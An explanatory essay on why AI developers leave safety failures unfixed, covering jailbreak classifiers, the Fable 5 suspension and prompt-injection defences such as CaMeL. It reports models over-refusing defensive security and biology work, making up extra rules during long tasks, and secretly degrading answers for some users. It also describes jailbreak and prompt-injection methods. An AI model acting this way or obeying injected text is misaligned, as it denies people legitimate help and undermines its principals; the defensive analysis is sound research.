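Courts could bring a company's own losses closer to society's by making it pay for the harm it causes. Bengio and colleagues are unsure whether existing liability law can do this for AI. Victims may struggle to trace a harm to a particular design choice, partly because companies don't publish full information about how they manage risk. Responsibility is also spread across those who develop a model, build applications on it, deploy those applications and use them.

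Even if liability were perfectly clear, a company couldn't lose more than it has. A disaster that did $100 billion of damage would bankrupt an AI developer just as one that did $10 trillion would, so the developer gains little extra by preventing the larger one. Kierans and colleagues compare this to nuclear power, where an accident could do more damage than the industry is able to compensate. They observe that the US Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which caps the industry's liability at the most insurance it can obtain, does not limit the damage itself.

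Bengio and colleagues write that a firm that delays a release for more testing risks losing market share to less cautious rivals. The firm loses those sales, but the customers still get a chatbot from a rival, so society may lose very little convenience. A developer can therefore lose more from a fix than society does, and also gain less from it. Both differences raise *q*.

The same weak incentives may lower *k*. Bengio and colleagues point out that companies may lack sufficient reason to invest in *research* to reduce harms, as well as in the precautions themselves. If nobody has looked very hard for a fix, probably none is known. An observer could then correctly infer from non-adoption that no fix is known, but would be wrong to infer that the problem is technically difficult, since a team might be able to solve it in six months and no company has had reason to hire one.

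### The tugboat radios

The third premise, that a developer adopts any known fix worth more to it than it costs, assumes that companies are quite diligent. A well-known legal case involves businesses that may not have been.

In March 1928 two tugs, the *T.J. Hooper* and the *Montrose*, left Virginia for the north, each towing three barges of coal. A gale caught them off New Jersey, and the last barge in each tow sank after the tugs had rescued the crews. The US government broadcast weather forecasts from Arlington twice a day. Four other tugs with similar tows had left the same afternoon and taken shelter behind the Delaware Breakwater before the storm. Three of their captains testified that they had received radio reports. The *Hooper* and the *Montrose* received none because their radios didn't work. One was usually out of order, and the other was home-made. Both belonged to the captains,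 because the tugs' owner had not supplied any.

The trial judge held that the owner should have provided working radios, and the owner appealed. Hand (1932) upheld the decision in *The T.J. Hooper*, writing that an adequate set could be had "at small cost" and was obviously a source of great protection. It made no difference that tug owners did not generally supply radios, because "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting a new device.

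The two judgments describe a more mixed practice than that remark has led people to assume. The case is known as one in which an entire trade neglected a cheap and familiar precaution, and Kierans and colleagues retell it in much this way, saying that leaving out a radio receiver was common practice. In the trial judgment, *The T.J. Hooper* (1931), Coxe cites a captain's testimony that 90 per cent of coastal tugs had radios, and finds that their use amounted "almost to a universal practice", though many of the sets belonged to the captains. Hand looked at what the owners did and found that only one line equipped its own tugs, while the others relied on their crews, if they had thought about it at all. He concluded that there was no custom either way: "some had them, some did not". His remark about a whole calling was about what the law would be if everyone had lagged, not a finding that everyone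 had.

Still, the case shows how badly non-adoption can mislead. In 1928, tug owners supplied hardly any radios, but most captains had their own sets aboard. An inspector who recorded only what the owners supplied could have concluded, by the reasoning people apply to jailbreaks, that nobody knew how to get a weather forecast to a tug at sea.

The case less clearly refutes the third premise. Hand thought that owners who had not adopted the device were "too slack", and they may not have thought about it, but they may also have calculated well. The coal and the two lost barges belonged to other people. The tugs' owner denied any duty to carry a radio and asked the court to limit its liability. If owners expected to escape most of the bill for a sinking, and their captains were already buying radios with their own money, a radio might not have been worth even its small cost to them. On that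 reading, the precaution was cheap for society but a poor purchase for the firm, which is a high *q* rather than a lapse.

The judgments changed this calculation by making the tugs' owner liable to the coal's owners and for half the loss of the barges. Kierans and colleagues argue from the case that, because American courts can ask whether a precaution was reasonable as well as whether it was usual, an AI developer might be negligent even if all its rivals had left out the same safeguard. They think this could give legal force to voluntary standards such as NIST's AI Risk Management Framework. If courts did hold developers to such a standard, failures would cost them more and *q* would fall, so an observer could infer more from the failures that remained.

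### Lapses and lost years

Slackness is easy to add to the formula. Let *s* be the probability that a developer fails to adopt a fix that would be worth its while, perhaps because the warning reached the wrong department or everyone was busy with the next release. The probability of non-adoption when a fix is known rises from *q* to *q* + (1 − *q*)*s*, and the Bayes factor becomes:

1 / (*q* + (1 − *q*)*s*)

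If *q* = 0.1 and *s* = 0.2, again only as illustrations, then ten of the 100 known fixes in the earlier example cost too much, and developers neglect 18 of the other 90. That leaves 28 unfixed failures with a known fix and 100 without one. The factor drops from 10 to about 3.6, and the probability that no fix is known drops from 91 to 78 per cent.

Slackness also limits how strong the evidence can be. Even if a failure is so damaging that no fix could cost too much, the factor can't exceed 1 divided by *s*. If *s* is 0.2, the limit is 5, so the evidence can raise an observer's probability that no fix is known from 50 per cent to at most 83 per cent.

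Non-adoption should become stronger evidence the longer it lasts, since a company that overlooks a fix this year may notice it next year. If the chance of neglecting a worthwhile fix is 0.2 each year, independently of other years, the chance of neglecting it for three years running is 0.008. The factor then rises from 3.6 to about 9.3. It never exceeds 10, however many years pass, because the fix may have been too expensive all along. If a company habitually ignores warnings, its chances of neglecting the fix aren't independent from year to year, so 9.3 is too high for that company.

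People often overestimate the evidence from long persistence because they in effect assume that the developer faces a new decision, with a new cost, every year. If *q* were 0.5 and each year's cost were independent of the last, five years of non-adoption would have a probability of about 3 per cent when a fix was known, and the factor would be 32. If the same cost blocked the fix in all five years, the factor would still be 2, as it was after the first. Real costs fall somewhere between these extremes. Computing gets cheaper, so a filter that was unaffordable in 2023 may be affordable now. Another year of non-adoption therefore adds more evidence if the price of the fix has dropped, and very little if nothing has changed.

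Counting companies raises the same difficulty. Ten rivals that all leave a failure in place may not provide ten independent pieces of evidence that no fix is known. If they all sell to the same impatient customers, the same cost may have kept them all from adopting a known fix.

The reason a failure goes unfixed can also change over several years without anyone outside noticing. Researchers might discover a fix in the third year that is too expensive to use. The failure would look the same in the fourth year as in the second, although a fix would by then be known.

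### When a cost comes to light

Suppose an observer has concluded from non-adoption that probably no fix is known. If she then learns that fixes for this sort of failure generally drive away a fifth of a product's users, she should become less confident, because the prospect of losing that many users would explain the non-adoption even if a fix were known.

The computer scientist Judea Pearl called this pattern explaining away. *Most Relevant Explanation in Bayesian Networks* (2014) defines it for an effect with several possible causes, where observing the effect and one of the causes makes the other causes less likely. In Pearl's example, which *The SP theory of intelligence* (2013) works through, a burglar alarm goes off, and a radio announcement then reports an earthquake. Earthquakes can set off alarms, so the owner has less reason to fear a burglar, but only because the announcement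 provides another explanation for the alarm.

Learning that fixes are expensive can cancel the support that non-adoption gave to the idea that no fix is known, but it can't count against that idea any further. In the table, raising *q* from 0.1 to 0.9 lowers the probability of ignorance from 0.91 to 0.53. Raising it to 1 would lower the probability to 0.5, which is where the observer began. To go below that, she would need evidence that a fix exists, such as a trial in which one worked. An internal memo reporting that a safeguard had stopped the failure in realistic tests, but had also driven away a fifth of the users, would be evidence both that a fix exists and that it is expensive, which makes it much more informative than a general impression that safety is expensive.

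Explaining away also has two conditions, which *Qualitative Propagation and Scenario-based Explanation of Probabilistic Reasoning* (2013) sets out in a theorem. The first is that the two causes are independent before anyone observes the effect. The second concerns how they combine, since evidence for one cause can make the other *more* credible if the two are far more effective together than separately. Ignorance and cost meet the second condition, because either is enough to prevent adoption on its own. It is less clear that they meet the first. Fixes may be expensive in a field precisely because researchers understand it poorly, in which case learning about high costs should lower *k* as well as raise *q*. The observer's confidence that no fix is known would then fall by less than the table suggests, and it might not fall at all.

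### Using the formula without the numbers

Outsiders can't look up *k*, *q* or *s*. Bengio and colleagues note that developers know what safety problems arose during development and how their models performed in internal tests, but leave much of this undisclosed. Anyone who used the formula to announce a 91 per cent chance that no fix for jailbreaks is known would therefore be presenting guesses as a calculation.

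Comparing two failures takes much less information than putting a number on either. The company with the rhyming pupils loses far more from free subscriptions than from gas recipes. The persistence of the subscription fault is therefore stronger evidence that no fix is known, whatever the value of *q*, unless that fault is also far more expensive to fix or the company is unusually careless about its own money. Two people who disagree completely about *k* can agree on this, because *k* does not appear in the Bayes factor.

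Under the formula, someone who starts from even odds and claims to be 90 per cent sure from non-adoption alone that no fix is known must believe that developers leave at most one in nine known fixes for similar failures unused, whatever the reason. People can test that belief by looking at how companies behave. Relevant evidence includes what the failure costs the company in fines and cancelled subscriptions, what the candidate fixes cost in trials, and how long the company took to install safeguards that cost it practically nothing. If it took two years to install those, the fact that a jailbreak has lasted for one year is weak evidence that nobody knows how to stop it.

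## Refusing more requests: filters against jailbreaks

A developer can reduce the number of successful jailbreaks by refusing more requests. Its safety classifier scores how dangerous each request or answer looks and blocks anything above a threshold. Lowering the threshold stops more attacks but also causes more false refusals, where the classifier blocks someone who wanted nothing dangerous. A developer whose model gets jailbroken nearly always has a stricter setting that it has chosen not to use.

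### Setting the threshold

Suppose the homework chatbot receives a million questions a day, and 100 of them are attempts to get a recipe for a poisonous gas. The company tries its classifier at three thresholds, with these invented results:

| Threshold | Attacks blocked | Attacks missed | Harmless questions blocked | Attacks as a share of everything blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lax | 80 | 20 | 500 (0.05%) | 14% |
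| Middle | 95 | 5 | 4,000 (0.4%) | 2% |
| Strict | 99 | 1 | 10,000 (1%) | 1% |

At the strict threshold, the classifier correctly classifies 99 per cent of attacks and 99 per cent of harmless questions, yet about 99 in every 100 questions it blocks are harmless. This is because the base rate, the share of all questions that are attacks, is so low. Harmless questions outnumber attacks by about 10,000 to one, so the 1 per cent of them that it wrongly blocks is about a hundred times the number of attacks. If one question in a hundred were an attack, the same classifier and threshold would block 9,900 attacks and 9,900 harmless questions in every million, which would be much easier to justify to a pupil whose question was blocked.

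Stopping each further attack also requires blocking more harmless questions than the last. Going from the lax threshold to the middle one stops 15 more attacks and blocks 3,500 more harmless questions, or about 230 per attack. Going from middle to strict stops only four more attacks and blocks 1,500 harmless questions for each. A company willing to block 500 harmless questions to stop one attack would choose the middle threshold and knowingly let five attacks a day through.

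A blocked attacker can also try again. If each attempt had an independent 1 per cent chance of getting past the strict threshold, a hundred attempts would have a 63 per cent chance of at least one success. Real attempts aren't independent, and the company can ban people who keep setting off the filter. Still, attackers' ability to retry is partly why developers worry most about universal jailbreaks. Making a weapon takes answers to many questions, and getting them is much harder if each question needs a new trick than if one trick works for all of them.

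### How the price fell

Anthropic's filters are the best documented. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) started from a written list of permitted and forbidden content, which they called a constitution. The list permitted explaining the properties of household chemicals, for example, and forbade content on purifying restricted chemicals. A language model then wrote examples of both kinds, and the researchers had these translated, paraphrased and rewritten in the style of known jailbreaks. They trained two classifiers on the examples. One checked what users typed, and the other checked the model's answer as it appeared and cut it off if it became dangerous.

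About 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours trying to get past a prototype, with a reward of up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, one that would get answers to all ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Nobody submitted a jailbreak that got all ten answers with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. But the prototype also refused about 44 per cent of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot site.

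So by early 2025 Anthropic had a filter that made universal jailbreaks in this area very hard to find, but no company could have sold a chatbot with it switched on. An outsider who jailbroke the ordinary Claude at the time would have been right to conclude that nobody could do much better without driving most customers away, but wrong to conclude that nobody knew how to do better.

Sharma and colleagues then lengthened the list of permitted content, adjusted the thresholds and varied the training examples more. With the same subject matter, refusals fell to about 1.74 per cent of traffic. A laxer threshold could explain some of that drop, but it would have let more attacks through. Attacks collected during the contest succeeded less often against the new version than against the prototype, so the methods themselves had evidently improved, although nobody had yet designed attacks specifically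 for the new version.

A further version covered only chemical weapons. In automated tests it cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86 per cent to under 5 per cent, while refusing an extra 0.38 per cent of traffic and adding 23.7 per cent to the computing needed to run the model. The extra refusals were down from 1.74 per cent, presumably in part because this version guarded against fewer subjects. The added computing was still more than twice the 10 per cent that Jan Leike, one of the paper's authors, had thought might be prohibitive.

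The researchers accepted less protection to keep false refusals low. When setting the thresholds, they first limited false refusals, for example to an increase of no more than half a percentage point on a sample of real multi-turn conversations. Then they searched for the thresholds that caught the most jailbreaks within those limits. A company whose customers tolerated more false refusals could have used the same classifier and caught more jailbreaks.

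Anthropic put a chemical-weapons version of the filter online for a week in February 2025 and invited the public to break it. According to Anthropic's post *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), 339 people spent roughly 3,700 hours trying. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four people did after that, one of them with a universal jailbreak. They had some help that a real attacker would lack, because the site told them immediately whether an answer was detailed enough, and Anthropic left the filter unchanged all week.

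*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) addresses the weaknesses that such attackers had found. Some attacks broke a request into innocent-looking pieces, and others got the model to disguise its answer so that a filter reading only the answer did not flag it. The researchers built a classifier that reads the question and the answer together, but it needed 50 per cent more computing than the earlier filters. To save money, they had a cheaper check read everything and send only suspicious conversations to this classifier. In the final version, the cheaper check is a linear probe, a simple formula applied to numbers the guarded model has already computed while writing its answer, so it needs almost no extra computing.

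| System | Computing relative to earlier generation | Serious vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier generation | 100% | 0.019 | 0.073% |
| Question and answer read together | 150% | 0.009 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 28% | 0.009 | 0.036% |
| Final version, with probe | 3.5% | 0.005 | 0.050% |

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the final version needs about 1 per cent extra computing and refuses 87 per cent less often than the original system. The computing figure is impressive, but the 87 per cent is less so because it compares 0.05 per cent with the 0.38 per cent from 2025. Anthropic had said that the earlier figure was not a statistically significant increase in its sample of 5,000 conversations. The final version refuses only about a third less often than the earlier generation in the table, and more often than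 the two systems that came between them.

The improvement in protection is likely but hard to measure. Attackers made about 198,000 attempts on the final version over about 1,700 hours and found one serious vulnerability, which was not universal. At the earlier generation's rate, they would have found three or four on average. But even at that rate, they would have found one or none about 12 per cent of the time by chance, assuming the attempts were independent. Such contests can also miss universal jailbreaks. Paid attackers found none in the two-stage system, but experts working outside the contest did, with considerable effort and automated tools.

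Despite these doubts, the drawbacks of a strong filter against one class of danger shrank in about a year from ruinous to easily manageable for a company. That took new methods, so the trade-off curve shifted.

### Who gets refused

An average refusal rate can hide a much higher rate for people who work near a dangerous subject. If 1 per cent of all questions were about chemistry and every false refusal fell on one of them, an overall false refusal rate of 0.05 per cent would mean refusing 5 per cent of chemistry questions. Sharma and colleagues found that their filter's extra refusals were more noticeable in chemistry.

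Computer security has a worse form of the same problem, because defenders study the same weaknesses as attackers and use many of the same tools. *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders* (Campbell, 2026) reports a study by the AI company Scale of 2,390 real exchanges from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition. In this American contest, student teams protect live computer systems against professional attackers. All the requests came from defenders, so every refusal was a false one.

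The models refused 12.2 per cent of the requests outright, and gave some other defenders answers too vague to use. They refused 43.8 per cent of requests about system hardening (closing off weak points before anyone attacks them), 34.3 per cent of requests to analyse malicious software, and none about reading system logs. Campbell attributes most of the difference to vocabulary. The models were 2.72 times as likely to refuse a request if it contained words such as "exploit" or "payload", even when the task was plainly defensive.

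Saying that the work was authorised made models more likely to refuse. When the researchers removed such statements from requests that models had refused, the refusal rate fell from 21.8 to 13.7 per cent. Campbell suggests that the models treated a claim of permission as a sign that the task was dangerous. He recommends that developers establish a user's authorisation outside the conversation.

The study counts only the defenders refused, not the attackers stopped by the same caution. Still, a safeguard that refuses nearly half of all requests to secure a computer, largely because of their wording, is probably well below the best that current methods allow. Some of the refusals that seem necessary for protection result from using a crude method.

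These refusals can also harm other people more than they harm the developer. If a chatbot won't discuss the malware that has just infected a hospital's computers, the hospital's security team might lose an hour, while the developer would lose at most a customer.

### What refusal training does to the rest of a model

Adding a separate classifier doesn't change the model it guards, whereas training the model to refuse can damage its other abilities. Researchers who study reasoning models, which are language models that write out their working before they answer, call this damage the safety tax, a form of alignment tax.

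Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, measured a particularly large drop in capability in a small model after safety training. Before the training, the model averaged 57.8 per cent on four tests of reasoning and knowledge, and gave safe responses to 38.3 per cent of prompts in three safety tests. After training on a set of short, direct refusals, its safety score rose to 99.5 per cent, but its average on the reasoning and knowledge tests fell to 18.5 per cent. Its score on one set of mathematics problems fell from 81.4 per cent to 10.2 per cent.

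The researchers suspected that the training examples hurt the model's reasoning because other models or people had written them in a style unlike its own. So they had the model rephrase the examples in its own words and trained it on the rephrased versions. Its reasoning score then fell only to 48.7 per cent, while its safety score was 96.3. About three-quarters of the original loss in reasoning had come from the way the examples were written.

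Rephrasing worked less well with another training set, where it raised the reasoning score only from 40.7 to 44.1 per cent. In the most successful case, it also reduced safe responses on a test of jailbreaks from 98.8 to 91.2 per cent. A result from a small research model is weak evidence of how much reasoning a leading company's model loses, but it does show why a single measurement of a fix's side effects can mislead. A developer that saw only the fall to 18.5 per cent could honestly report that refusal training ruins reasoning, when a better way of preparing the same examples would have avoided most of the loss.

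A more speculative claim is that strict refusal training makes models misbehave in other ways. In *Further Meditations on the “Sorry Dave-idad, I’m afraid I can’t do that” Incident*, posted to LessWrong in November 2026 after an AI system had in effect refused to obey his co-founder, simeon_c argues that training a model to resist every attempt to misuse it leaves it "paranoid" about anything near the forbidden subjects. He recommends removing most cybersecurity safeguards, keeping the separate classifiers for biology, and testing whether models behave worse as requests get closer to hacking. He reports no such tests, so the claim is one author's hypothesis. If it were true, counts of false refusals would understate the harm done by strict training.

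Anthropic has acknowledged a problem that looks somewhat similar. In Infobae's *"Claude no sabotea el trabajo", asegura un ejecutivo de Anthropic* (2026), a company executive describes an "excess of caution" in two of its models, which make up extra rules during long tasks and keep following them after they stop being useful. He denies that Anthropic trained Claude to sabotage work, and does not blame training against misuse. The behavior is compatible with simeon_c's hypothesis, but a model could develop it in many other ways.

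### The suspension of Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. It used the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards and was available only to selected partners for defensive security work. Because the model was unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software, Anthropic set Fable's classifiers to block many requests that it knew were probably harmless. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls this a safety margin and says the margin was much larger than in any earlier launch.

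When a classifier blocked a request, the system passed it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. A false refusal was less annoying because the user got a weaker model's answer instead of none, and a company can set a stricter threshold when its mistakes annoy people less. Users were still annoyed, though. Anthropic had expected fewer than 5 per cent of sessions to trigger the switch, according to IlSoftware.it's *Claude Fable 5*, but an immunologist reported triggering it with ordinary cancer terminology. On the second day, the question "What is protein?" was enough to trigger it, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*.

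That was largely deliberate. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company launched the model with almost all biology questions blocked because refining the filter first would have delayed the launch by weeks or months. This closely resembles the homework company's rule of refusing every chemistry question. Anthropic could accept such a broad block because most of Fable's users wanted the model for other things.

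Users did get one restriction removed. At launch, Fable secretly gave worse answers to people who appeared to be developing advanced AI models. After two days of protest, Anthropic openly switched them to Opus 4.8 instead.

On 12 June, three days after the launch, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality as they logged in, so it cut off everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5*, called the order the first known American use of export controls of its kind. Other Anthropic models stayed available.

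The government had learned of a report by researchers at Amazon, who had found a way past Fable's safeguards. Their prompts got the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic called the flaws minor and argued that a narrow jailbreak did not justify recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people. Anthropic also said the government had offered only verbal evidence.

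Over the next two weeks, Anthropic trained a new classifier to block the behaviour described in the report. Anthropic says the classifier stops the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases but also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and users regained access to Fable the next day.

Anthropic maintains that the behaviour was never very dangerous. When it tested less capable models, including Opus 4.8 and rivals such as GPT-5.5, they found the same flaws, and every model it tried could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic ran these tests itself, on a finding that had taken its product off the market, so the results need independent confirmation. If the results are right, the fix achieved rather little, because Fable now blocks the request and passes it to Opus 4.8, which could find the same flaws.

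### Whether the government asked for the impossible

Gary Marcus, in *Trump asks the impossible of Anthropic*, sees the ban as confirming his long-standing doubts about large language models. He argues that every guardrail so far has been too restrictive or too permissive, and that this is a problem with generative AI in general, not with Anthropic. He concludes that society must restrict such models until somebody invents a better technology, or live with the consequences.

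Anthropic agrees with him about perfection. It says that making any AI model fully robust to jailbreaks is "probably impossible", and had said much the same at Fable's launch. But it concludes instead that developers should make jailbreaks narrow or hard to find, watch for the ones that succeed, and shut them down quickly. Anthropic also has an obvious interest in this claim about robustness, because the government has just banned its product over a jailbreak and it would like everyone to believe that no rival could have prevented one.

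Neither of them has a proof, and the published impossibility theorems don't supply one for Anthropic's filters. It also isn't clear that the government asked for perfection. Anthropic says the order gave no details of the security concern. Whatever officials had originally wanted, they accepted an achievable fix, lifting the controls after the company had dealt with one technique.

Marcus's point about guardrails fairly describes the trade-off in choosing a threshold. But the classifiers Anthropic tested between 2025 and 2026 show that this trade-off can become much less severe. Whether a filter is still too restrictive then depends on who uses it, and biologists had a much stronger complaint about Fable than accountants did.

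### What the ban revealed

The ban sharply lowered *q*, the chance that a known fix would cost Anthropic more than it was worth, because almost any fix that got Fable back on sale would have been worth the cost. A narrow fix appeared in under three weeks, but no general fix for jailbreaks did.

Anthropic trained the classifier after the report arrived and may not have known about the technique before, so the episode doesn't show that it had been holding back the narrow fix to spare its customers. But it clearly knew how to train such a classifier. If the same report had come through an ordinary bug bounty, Anthropic might well have decided that the behaviour was harmless and that programmers would resent the extra refusals. An observer who found the technique still working a year later could then have cited it as proof that nobody knew how to stop it.

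The lack of a general fix is some evidence that none is known, or at least none that would leave a product worth selling. It would be stronger evidence if the government had demanded one. Once officials accepted a narrow fix, Anthropic had no reason to pursue a broader one, and eighteen days was hardly long enough to invent it. Anthropic could also have blocked nearly all security work, as it had blocked nearly all biology. This much stricter measure might not have stopped every jailbreak, and it would have made Fable much less useful to programmers. We can't tell from this episode whether Anthropic would have accepted that to get its product back.

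### Loosening since July

Anthropic has since put much of its effort into restoring access that the filters had removed. In August it rewrote the biology classifier's rules and retrained the classifier, which cut the number of biology requests passed to another model by about 85 per cent. Ordinary questions about symptoms and school biology now mostly get through. Fable still passes requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to a less capable model.

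Fable 5.1 followed in September. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, programmers could expect around 60 per cent fewer interruptions per session from the cybersecurity safeguards. Part of the reduction came from changing what counted as a failure. Anthropic now allowed the model to look for software vulnerabilities, though not to write code that exploits them. Finding vulnerabilities was most of what the Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to do in June, so within about two months of Fable's return, Anthropic was allowing something close to the behaviour that had led to the ban.

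It also relaxed a safeguard outside the model. At launch, Anthropic required customers to let it keep their Fable data for 30 days so that it could study jailbreaks, and it admitted that this had "real costs for us with customers". Eligible customers can now use Fable without letting Anthropic keep their data, while it introduces a system that stores the data on the customers' own infrastructure.

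Anthropic has opened programmes that vet security professionals and life scientists whose work the filters obstruct, and then give them models with fewer restrictions. This is roughly what Campbell had recommended, since it settles authorisation before the conversation starts. It should also mean that Fable's filter blocks fewer harmless security requests by mistake, as vetted defenders move to other models.

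The most recent change came with Fable 5.2 in November. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that in early testing Fable 5.2 blocked about 55 per cent fewer requests than Fable 5.1, with about 60 per cent fewer blocked in cybersecurity and 40 per cent fewer in biology. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before. Outsiders can't confirm that from the drop in blocked requests, because a laxer threshold alone would also cause one.

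## Taking tools away: defences against injected instructions

In prompt injection, an AI agent obeys an instruction that a stranger has planted in an email, web page or file. Nobody knows how to train a model to reliably ignore such instructions, but developers can limit the damage by restricting what an agent can do once it has read a stranger's text. These restrictions make the agent less useful, and OpenAI leaves its strictest set off unless a customer asks for it.

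### One stream of text

Suppose a recruiter's software uses a language model to score a job applicant's CV. The software combines its own instruction and the CV into one text, which the model continues by predicting the next token (a word or part of a word). If the applicant has hidden an instruction in the CV to approve it, the model may follow that instruction as if the recruiter had written it, because a model has no built-in distinction between data and instructions. This example and explanation come from *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC).

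Prompt injection looks similar to SQL injection, in which an attacker types a command into a web form and the database runs it. Programmers can prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which keep data separate from the command so that the database never runs it. Language models have no such separation, and David C thinks there is "a good chance" that prompt injection will never have an equally complete fix.

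Even a complete fix can go unused, as happened with the tugboat radios. SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010, when many websites relied on databases but few had dealt with the risk.

### What training has achieved

Developers train models to rank a user's instructions above anything in a document, and newer models are much harder to mislead. Much of the evidence comes from *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of 97 ordinary tasks in email, workplace chat, banking and travel, in which some of the material an agent reads contains an attacker's instructions.

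In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) ran 949 attacks on each of five models, using a version of AgentDojo that divides the work among several agents. With no defence outside the model, 36.1 per cent of attacks succeeded against GPT-4.1, 1.5 per cent against Claude Fable 5, and none against GPT-5.5. The researchers warn against concluding that GPT-5.5 is immune, because entrants in a large public competition found successful attacks on every leading model tested. A low success rate for attacks can also reflect a model's incompetence. Only 2.1 per cent of attacks worked on Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, but that model completed only 28 per cent of its ordinary tasks, so it may have failed at the attackers' tasks too.

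Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, calls 99 per cent "a failing grade" in security because attackers can keep trying until they find something that works. He knows of no reliable way to make a model follow instructions in one part of a text and ignore them in another. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) calls prompt injection a "fundamental, unsolved weakness in all LLMs". The admission is especially credible because a company that builds agents would presumably prefer to announce a solution.

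It is harder to know whether the problem will *never* be solved. David C bases his argument on how today's models work, and he hedges it. He doesn't prove that a future model couldn't keep instructions and data apart.

### A plan written before reading

In 2025 a group at Google and ETH Zurich, led by Edoardo Debenedetti, published CaMeL, a design that protects an agent even when injected text fools one of its models. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) and Willison explain how it works. Suppose a user asks an assistant to find Bob's address in her last email and send him a reminder about tomorrow's meeting.

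1. A language model called the planner sees only her request. It writes a short program: fetch the last email, get Bob's address from it, send the reminder to that address. The planner never sees the email itself.
2. Ordinary software, called the interpreter, runs the program. It fetches the email and attaches labels recording where the email came from and who may read it.
3. A second language model, the reader, extracts the address. It has no tools, so an instruction in the email to forward the whole inbox achieves nothing.
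4. The interpreter labels the address as untrusted, because it came from an untrusted email.
5. Before sending the reminder, the interpreter checks a rule, such as one that allows messages only to known contacts. If the address is unfamiliar, it can ask the user for approval.

Willison had proposed separating the planner from the reader in 2023, but without CaMeL's labels and rules. The CaMeL researchers pointed out that a malicious email could still lead the reader to return the wrong address, and the planner's program, though sensible, would then send the message there.

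The guarantee is that untrusted text cannot add a step to the plan. It doesn't depend on anybody recognising an attack, so more persuasive wording doesn't help the attacker. Safety classifiers offer no such guarantee, because a request that looks harmless enough will get through.

### What the plan costs

A planner that cannot see the data has to guess what it will contain. Suppose the last email says that Bob has left the company and that his replacement's address is on the staff page. An ordinary agent would check the staff page, but a CaMeL agent can do this only if the planner allowed for it in advance. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that most of their CaMeL agents' failures on ordinary tasks happened because the planner had committed to a plan too early.

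Estimates of how much CaMeL reduces performance on ordinary tasks vary widely. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that in the original tests it stopped nearly all AgentDojo attacks "while maintaining comparable task performance". Later tests by other teams have been less favourable. In *SecureClaw* (2026), which proposes a rival design, an adapted version of CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks (30 per cent), while the rival completed 59. Without any such defence, four of the models that Peters-Gill and colleagues tested completed between 73 and 89 per cent of the same 97 tasks, and a much weaker fifth model completed 23 per cent. Different teams produced these figures with different setups, so the gap between 30 per cent and the undefended scores is only a rough guide to how much the defence reduces task completion.

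Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, tested CaMeL's two main parts on AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks, running it once with only the split between planner and reader and once with the rules on data as well. They also tested their own agent, Randori. The attack figures below are totals from completed runs across all the models they used with each design.

| Design | Ordinary tasks completed | Attacks that succeeded |
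|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, rules off | 67–71% | 5 of 622 |
| CaMeL, rules on | 37.5% | 0 of 588 |
| Randori | 65–75% | 2 of 1,296 |

The rules stopped the few attacks that the split had missed, but they prevented the agent from doing nearly half of the tasks it could otherwise do. Few developers would enable them given these figures. But the benchmark's attackers did not adapt to the defence, and real ones would, so the rules are probably more useful than they appear in the table.

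Randori did better by letting the planner declare, before it sees any outside data, which data it will trust and for what purpose. It also rehearses its plan on made-up data first. Both successful attacks involved the same task. The user told the agent to read a file and make the payment it described, but the attacker had replaced the file's contents. A rule about where data comes from cannot distinguish a false bill from an honest one in the same file. When the planner could not declare data trusted in advance, Randori blocked this attack but completed fewer ordinary tasks.

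Between 2025 and 2026, researchers apparently found a way to get most of CaMeL's protection while giving up much less. But the comparison covered only sixteen tasks, the margins of error are around 20 percentage points, and Garby and colleagues were comparing their own method with someone else's.

Peters-Gill and colleagues, one of whom helped design CaMeL, had less reason to make it look bad. On a set of industrial maintenance tasks, with the data rules off, they found that CaMeL reduced task success by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by only 13.4 points for the two strongest. Better models write better plans, so the loss may continue to shrink. However, the strongest models also resisted nearly all the AgentDojo attacks without CaMeL, so developers have less visible reason to accept even the smaller loss.

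### What CaMeL leaves unprotected

CaMeL protects the list of steps better than it protects the information passing through them. An attacker who cannot add a step may still influence which of the planned steps the agent takes. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, studied this in agents that operate a computer by viewing its screen and clicking. A fake button could make such an agent take the wrong branch of its own plan. The rules on data don't help much here, because the effect of a click depends on what is on the screen. A rule can forbid emails to strangers, but the same click might close an advertisement or delete a file.

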